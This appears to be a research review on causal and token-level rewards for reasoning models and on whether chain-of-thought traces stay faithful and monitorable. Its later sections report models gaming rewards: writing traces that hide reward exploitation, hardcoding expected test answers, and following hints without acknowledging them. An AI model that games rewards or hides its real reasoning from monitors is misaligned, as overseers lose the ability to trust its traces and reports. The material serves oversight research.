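Random and shuffled credit shortened the responses by about a quarter with almost no change in accuracy. Shorter responses are therefore poor evidence that a score has identified redundant text. But the three-point gain in accuracy depended on matching the responsibilities to the right steps. These results come from a single training seed, and the judge's links agreed with the consensus of three other language models in only 77 percent of cases.

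### How much shorter than plain GRPO?

Ordinary GRPO also shortened responses in these experiments, so it is a better baseline than the model before training, which papers on shortening often use. The benchmarks differ between methods, so the numbers in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model | Before training | GRPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECS | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2%, 9,340 tokens | 49.2%, 6,814 | 47.8%, 4,000 |
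| DECS | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.6%, 7,857 tokens | 63.9%, 6,929 | 62.5%, 3,968 |
| SWAP | Qwen3-14B | 75.9%, 8,325 tokens | 77.4%, 6,975 | 77.6%, 4,324 |
| RECAP | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.6%, 1,402 tokens | 79.0%, 466 | 81.9%, 352 |
| RECAP | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.0%, 1,202 tokens | 86.2%, 870 | 89.1%, 976 |
| TokenProbe (without the bonus) | Qwen3-0.6B | 40.7%, 5,890 tokens | 42.3%, 4,461 | 42.3%, 2,023 |

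DECS uses about 40 percent fewer tokens than GRPO but is 1.4 points less accurate on both models. Losing useful checks could explain the drop, but so could using part of each update to shorten responses. SWAP uses 38 percent fewer tokens and TokenProbe 55 percent fewer, with no loss of accuracy. On the distilled reasoning model, RECAP's responses are 12 percent longer than GRPO's and its accuracy is 2.9 points higher.

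### Why accuracy doesn't show that the checks survived

Let $f$ be the share of first drafts that are correct and $c$ the share of wrong drafts that the model repairs. If checks never spoil a correct draft, the final accuracy is

$$f + (1 - f)\,c$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.80 and $c$ is 0.5 before training, so accuracy is 0.90. If training raises $f$ to 0.92 and reduces $c$ to zero, accuracy rises to 0.92 even though the model no longer repairs its mistakes. The loss would show up only on harder problems, where more first drafts are wrong.

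The main experiments with DECS, SWAP, RECAP and TokenProbe measure accuracy and length after training. They do not measure $c$, but some offer indirect evidence about it. Jiang and colleagues found that words associated with self-correction and verification became much rarer after training, while "Alternatively" remained about as common. They interpret this as the removal of unnecessary reflection. They also found that the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model was about as likely as the original to solve a problem at least once in up to 128 attempts. This suggests that it can still solve a similar range of problems, but it is weak evidence about checking, because a single attempt with a correct first draft counts as success.

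For SWAP, Li and colleagues deleted steps from 570 correct traces and resampled the rest. Deleting high-scoring steps lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 1.3 for low-scoring steps. This supports the score as a measure of how much those correct answers depended on each step. But all the traces ended correctly, so the test can't show what a low-scoring check would have done in a trace that went wrong.

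RECAP reduced the share of steps with no path to the final answer to 5–6 percent, compared with 20–25 percent under GRPO, depending on which model acted as the judge that linked the steps. Some of these dead ends were presumably abandoned attempts that could be removed without losing anything useful. However, a check that confirms the result probably counts as a dead end too, because the judge's instructions link the final answer only to the steps that directly produce it.

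The clearest evidence that shortening can remove useful checks is a failed experiment with TokenProbe's confidence scores. The researchers used the scores to shorten traces from stronger models, then fine-tuned smaller models on the shortened traces. Removing low-confidence text also removed more than 90 percent of phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me re-check". In one dataset, these phrases fell from 8.5 to 0.6 per trace. One of the fine-tuned models added up the divisors of 220, got 234 instead of 284, and gave a wrong answer without correcting the error. The paper concludes that low confidence can't distinguish a valuable correction from pointless hesitation.

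The paper argues that reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model keeps its full traces and is rewarded when a correction leads to the right answer. That is plausible, but TokenProbe still uses the same confidence scores to decide which tokens to penalize in long correct responses. The next section also describes a case in which rewards for causal importance reduced self-correction.

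Planting errors in reasoning traces would directly test whether training removes useful checks. One could change a correct intermediate result to a wrong one in 200 unfinished traces and have the model continue each one, both before and after training. If the share of errors it repaired fell from 50 to 40 percent, the drop would be about two standard errors from zero. Repeating the test without the planted errors would show how many tokens the model uses to confirm correct work. A model that had learned to check selectively would use fewer tokens on the correct traces and still repair as many errors in the others.

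## Do they make the written reasoning more faithful?

Planting an error in a trace tests whether a model repairs its mistakes, but it can also show whether the model uses what it has written. If the error changes neither the later text nor the answer, the model may have reached its answer without the trace. This matters for oversight because developers and outside evaluators read traces to find out why a model did something, and a trace is evidence of this only if the answer depends on it.

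Whether the answer depends on the trace is separate from whether a reader can follow the trace and whether its steps are right. "12 × 3 = 36. 36 − 4 = 32" is readable and correct even if the model had settled on 32 before writing it. "12 × 3 = 38. 38 − 4 = 34" is just as readable, and the answer may well depend on it, but it is wrong. The answer could also depend on correct shorthand that a reader can't understand. Reading a trace is a poor way to judge dependence, since Du and colleagues found that language models are bad at recognizing which steps mattered.

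Outcome rewards can produce reasoning traces that don't match the output. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with rewards that contradicted the prompt. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only responses that exceeded it earned the reward. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their traces were mostly about how to stay within it. Across three tasks, a second model that read the prompt and the trace flagged only 18 percent of the responses that exploited the reward.

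### Two scores for a whole trace

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, from April 2026, measures dependence and readability separately. Its score for dependence is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). The researchers cut the trace off after each token in turn and make the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's original answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after the whole trace, then

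$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\big\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it compares two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities $p_k$ and $p_T$. Measured in bits, the divergence runs from 0 when the coins are identical to 1 when one always lands heads and the other always lands tails. CIR is zero if the answer was as probable at the start of the trace as at the end.

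The score for readability is the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). The researchers delete the answer from the trace, which leaves $o'$, and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to follow the trace to an answer $\hat{y}$ with and without the question $q$:

$$\text{SR} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}(q, o') = \hat{y}(o') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Despite its name, SR does not measure whether the trace raises the chance of a correct answer. A clear but wrong trace can score 1. A trace so vague that the verifier gives no answer either time would also score 1 under the printed formula, although the many scores near zero suggest that the code excludes this case.

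Both scores apply to whole traces, so in training every token of a response gets the same score. CIR truncates the trace at every token, and the change from $p_{k-1}$ to $p_k$ would be a sufficiency score for token $k$, but CIR averages over the positions and loses these per-token differences.

### More accurate answers that need the trace less

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Two Qwen models of other sizes and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also ended with low scores on many tasks. On one number puzzle, the Llama model's entire trace became "reasoning process here", placeholder text copied from the prompt.

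A low score often meant that the model didn't need to reason. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, models trained to answer directly were about 5 points more accurate than those trained to reason first. On the other tasks, the reasoning models were 18 points more accurate. The hardest problems in the MATH dataset also seem to require reasoning. Outcome rewards raised accuracy on these problems from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

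Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped on eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero. The researchers had a stronger model, o3-mini, write explanations as if for a student and trained the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. The table gives approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
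| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Final accuracy rose from about 30 percent without examples to between 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets.

The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. For CIR, the researchers used ten truncations per trace instead of one per token. Adding either score to the reward generally raised both scores, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The gain in SR also remained in a stricter test that removed any paraphrase of the question from the trace.

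Some published examples show that traces can become more specific without becoming correct. One task asks for the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of zeros and ones alternate. A model trained with the CIR reward wrote two lists of about twenty arbitrary-looking numbers and answered 557. A model trained with SR concluded that the task was impossible because both alternating patterns needed the same number of swaps. For the string quoted in its trace, three swaps are enough if any two characters can trade places.

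CIR can reward such nonsense. Nobody could guess 557 before reading the trace, so its probability may rise from almost 0 to almost 1, and CIR measures that rise. Wrong answers also receive the reward. With the weight of 1 that the researchers used, a wrong answer can receive nearly 0.7 with natural logarithms or nearly 1 in bits, while a correct answer receives 1 plus its own CIR. On a task that the model rarely solves, giving a wrong answer that nobody could guess may be the easiest way to get a reward.

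### Holding back the answer or becoming fragile

*CRoS*, from October 2026, compares several causal rewards in the same training setup and finds that models can satisfy them in unwanted ways. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on a logic task and a number-grid puzzle, and gave the causal rewards only for correct answers. Besides CIR and SR, they tested two rewards based on whether the answer changes. Early Answering cuts the trace at five points and has the model answer at each one. Adding Mistakes inserts an error into a step and lets the model continue.

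The two truncation rewards, CIR and Early Answering, led to short traces with little content. Traces averaged 316 tokens with CIR and 350 with Early Answering, compared with 1,890 with the outcome reward alone. A language-model judge rated 31 percent of the steps as informative with CIR and 41 percent with Early Answering, compared with 52 percent with the outcome reward. Fewer than a third of the traces from the truncation rewards explicitly derived the final answer.

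*CRoS* attributes this to guessing. If the trace contains little information, the model has to guess, and a second guess after truncation will often differ from the first. This explanation works for Early Answering. If a model ignores its trace and guesses among ten options, its answer changes at nine cuts out of ten, for a score of 0.9. But the same behavior gives a CIR of zero, because the probability of the answer is one in ten at every cut.

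Another weakness of CIR is that it rewards late answers. Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.10 until the trace states the result and 0.99 afterward. The divergence between these probabilities is about 0.72 bits. If the result comes at the end of the trace, CIR is close to 0.72, whether the earlier text was careful working or filler. If the model then spends as many tokens checking the result as it took to reach it, CIR drops to 0.36, because the divergence is zero throughout the check. CIR therefore penalizes the kind of useful check discussed in the last section, which may explain part of the shortening.

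Adding Mistakes rewards a model when an inserted error changes its answer, so a model that notices the error and repairs it earns nothing. Words such as "wait" or "actually" appeared in 12 percent of traces, down from 18 percent with the outcome reward. On a task that requires trying different combinations of numbers, the share of steps that tried a calculation fell from 80 to 31 percent. The answers may have come to depend more on the trace, but in a way that makes the model less likely to catch its own mistakes.

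In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tested a truncation reward on an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. A correct decision earned a reward of 1, plus 0.3 if cutting the written reasoning short would have changed the decision. Training did not make the model's decisions depend more on its written reasoning or improve any other measure of faithfulness.

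A control experiment suggests why. Without any reasoning, the untrained model decided to speak almost every time, so truncation could change a decision just by pushing the model toward speaking. Replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than truncation did. Keeping the first half of the real trace pulled decisions back toward the original ones, so the content mattered, but less than the truncation results suggested. Mendi and Bent also found that repeated runs with the same reward differed more than runs with different rewards, which is a reason to distrust comparisons based on one run each.

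Rewarding single steps has been tested only on a small scale. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* removes a random step and rewards the model if the answer changes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 grade-school problems, this method earned a higher average reward than GRPO. But the researchers also measured the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without a step, and it stayed at about 0.0000035. By that measure, the answers hardly depended on any single step. The researchers considered the training stable because the divergence stayed above −0.05, but a KL divergence can never be negative.

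### Scrambling the steps

*CRoS* argues that truncating the trace (Early Answering) and inserting errors (Adding Mistakes) both change the information in it, so the answer may react to that change rather than to the loss of the reasoning. To show this, the researchers placed a sentence that reveals the answer at different positions in the trace. Depending on the position, the Early Answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and the Adding Mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54. The score from their own method ranged from 0.07 to 0.12.

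This comparison is less decisive than it looks. The first two scores are shares of changed answers, while the third is a difference in log-probabilities, so the widths of their ranges aren't comparable. The highest *CRoS* score is 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times for Adding Mistakes and 2.7 times for Early Answering. A truncation score can also reasonably depend on sentence position, because a model that has read the answer early in the trace can answer without the rest.

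Their alternative, also called CRoS, keeps every step but shuffles the order. With $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token of the model's answer, and $\tilde{o}^{(j)}$ for a shuffled version of the trace, the score is

$$F = \ell(o) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{o}^{(j)})$$

The researchers use two shuffles per trace and count each line as a step. They rank the correct responses to a question by $F$ and add between −0.3 and +0.3 to each response's reward according to its rank. The table shows accuracy on five unseen tasks, how often the models followed a misleading hint in the prompt, and how often the trace acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer.

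| Reward | Accuracy | Followed the hint | Acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.0% | 10.6% | 20.2% |
| Outcome only | 41.8% | 13.9% | 18.8% |
| Early Answering | 34.2% | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 19.1% | 10.7% |
| Adding Mistakes | 43.0% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| SR | 43.8% | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 21.8% | 34.0% |

CRoS avoided the collapse in length. Its traces averaged 1,762 tokens, and 74 percent of them explicitly derived the answer. Its lead in accuracy is probably smaller than in the table, because with 500 problems per task instead of 100, CRoS scored 44.9 percent and the outcome reward scored 43.6 percent. The ranking doesn't explain the difference between CRoS and CIR, since CIR with the same ranking and weight still did worse than the outcome reward alone.

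The rise in acknowledged hints is the best evidence that a causal reward can make traces more informative about why a model gave its answer. The rise remained when the researchers counted only explicit mentions of the hint's source (26.0 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for the outcome reward). But the model also followed hints more often, so someone reading the traces may miss more of the hints that changed an answer, even though more are acknowledged. If the two rates refer to the same questions, the model followed a hint without acknowledging it in about 14 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for the outcome reward and 8 percent before training.

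The model also became less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. The researchers suggest that when an answer relies more on the trace, anything that enters the trace can affect it more. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports a similar pattern across 11 models. Models whose answers depended more on single steps tended to be swayed more by users' suggestions, though with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.09).

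CRoS produced more correct answers, but the reasoning behind them was no more likely to be sound, according to a judge model. Before training, 36.0 percent of single attempts had the right answer and 15.3 percent had both the right answer and sound reasoning, so the reasoning was sound for 42 percent of correct answers. After training with CRoS, the figures were 45.8 and 19.4 percent, which is again 42 percent. The outcome reward gave the same share.

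Shuffling may also have its own loophole, because it can reward a model for leaving out intermediate results that a reader would want to see. The lines "12 × 3 = 36" and "36 − 4 = 32" show the answer in any order, so their score is close to zero. The steps "Start with 12", "triple it" and "subtract 4" score higher because they give 32 in the original order but 24 if the subtraction comes before the tripling. The published results show no sign that models learned to do this, but they might with a larger weight or longer training.

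### Would token-level rewards fail in the same way?

The experiments on token-level methods in earlier sections mostly measured accuracy and length, so we have to work out from the formulas whether those methods share these failures.

A sufficiency score based on the answer's likelihood doesn't reward a late answer, because the changes in likelihood at each token add up to the same total wherever the result appears in the trace. A check after the result adds about zero to that total. But the score still rewards an early guess that happens to be right.

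Necessity scores have more of these problems. With a fixed suffix, stating a result twice makes each statement look unnecessary, so the model gets a higher reward for stating it once and not checking it. With a regenerated suffix, the score is higher when the model fails to repair errors. Suppose a correct trace always leads to the right answer, and an experimenter replaces 36 with 38. If the model repairs such errors eight times in ten, the necessity of the 36 is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, but if it never repairs them, the necessity is 1. A test that samples a single new answer would also reward guessing, for the same reason that a filler word can get a PN of 0.5.

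The effect also depends on how the score enters the update. CIR and Adding Mistakes compare whole responses, so a fragile response can score higher than a robust one. A credit weight that averages 1 over each response, like OAR's, can only shift credit from checks to calculations within a response, so a fragile response gets no more credit in total. This still favors fragile reasoning, though less strongly, because the model can learn to prefer continuations with larger weights.

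CRoS limits fragility in another way, by computing its score with a frozen copy of the model from before training. The trained model therefore can't raise the score by changing how it reacts to a shuffled trace. A token-level reward could also use a frozen copy, but in both cases the score measures whether the frozen copy's answer depends on the trace. The trained model could write a trace that the frozen copy would need, while getting its own answer some other way. Checking for this would require repeating the intervention on the trained model.

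### Changing the update instead of the reward

A causal reward invites the model to find the cheapest way to earn it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the update uses it. They want information to flow from the prompt to the trace and from there to the answer, without a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. They require a faithful trace to meet three conditions:

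- **Sufficiency:** the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

They tried four ways of discouraging the shortcut. One stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the software computes the update. Another leaves this attention in place but blocks the gradient that would strengthen it. A method called FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes it less useful as a source for the answer. The most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the parameter update. For a layer with inputs $X$, weights $W$ and bias $b$, it computes

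$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + \big(X \odot (1-m)\big)\,\text{sg}(W) + b$$

where $m$ is 1 at trace positions and 0 elsewhere, and sg is a stop-gradient. The output $Y$ is the same as usual, but the prompt and answer positions no longer contribute directly to the change in $W$.

The researchers first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75 percent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. All four methods made it mention hints much more often. The researchers also changed the hint in either the prompt or the trace, which is a better test of whether the answer depends on the trace than counting mentions. The ordinary model came to react more to changes in the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two attention methods, the trace had at least about as much influence as the prompt.

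In a second task, 4- and 12-billion-parameter models had to repair faulty programs and could pass the visible tests by storing the expected answers in a table. The models learned to do this under every method, and only about a third of the 4-billion-parameter model's programs passed hidden tests. The written reasoning described a normal bug fix after ordinary training, but after training with CoT Gradient it usually contained the table, so a reader could see the cheating.

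The effect also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without hints. When the researchers added wrong hints afterward, the model trained with CoT Gradient followed them about as often as the one trained without it, but about 90 percent of its traces showed some sign of the hint. That share declined during ordinary training. The two models were equally accurate without hints. CRoS also raised the share of hints that were acknowledged, but its model followed the wrong hints more often.

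Jia and colleagues' measures of faithfulness call for caution. They tested the measures on two models whose traces acknowledged an influential hint 89 and 54 percent of the time. A necessity score based on removing the whole trace ranked the models in the wrong order. A gradient-based score ranked them correctly, but with only two models, a random score would do so half the time. The gradient-based score also adds up gradients over all trace tokens, so a trace may look more necessary just because it is longer.

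### What a necessary trace can leave out

Completeness is the hardest of the three conditions for a token-level reward to enforce. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems the models could not solve without reasoning. They counted a trace as necessary if the model gave the same answer less than 1 percent of the time without reasoning. They then removed one fact from the prompt, such as the patient's sex in a medical diagnosis, and measured how often the model still reached that answer. The drop in this rate, divided by the original rate, is a lower bound on the share of those answers that the fact influenced. The same formula gives the lower bound on a token's probability of necessity. If a smaller share of the traces mention the fact, some of them must leave out a fact that influenced the answer.

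On a hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers for which the trace was necessary, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24 percent. The traces almost never showed this influence. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need the trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then take a fact such as the patient's age directly from the prompt when it settles on a diagnosis. The answer then depends on a readable trace whose steps may all be correct, even though the trace omits a fact that influenced the answer.

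Deleting, masking or replacing tokens would not reveal the omission, because these interventions test only what the model wrote. The unit conversions would correctly get high necessity scores. The trace doesn't mention the patient's sex, so there is no token to score for it, and its influence shows up only when someone changes it in the prompt and compares the answers.
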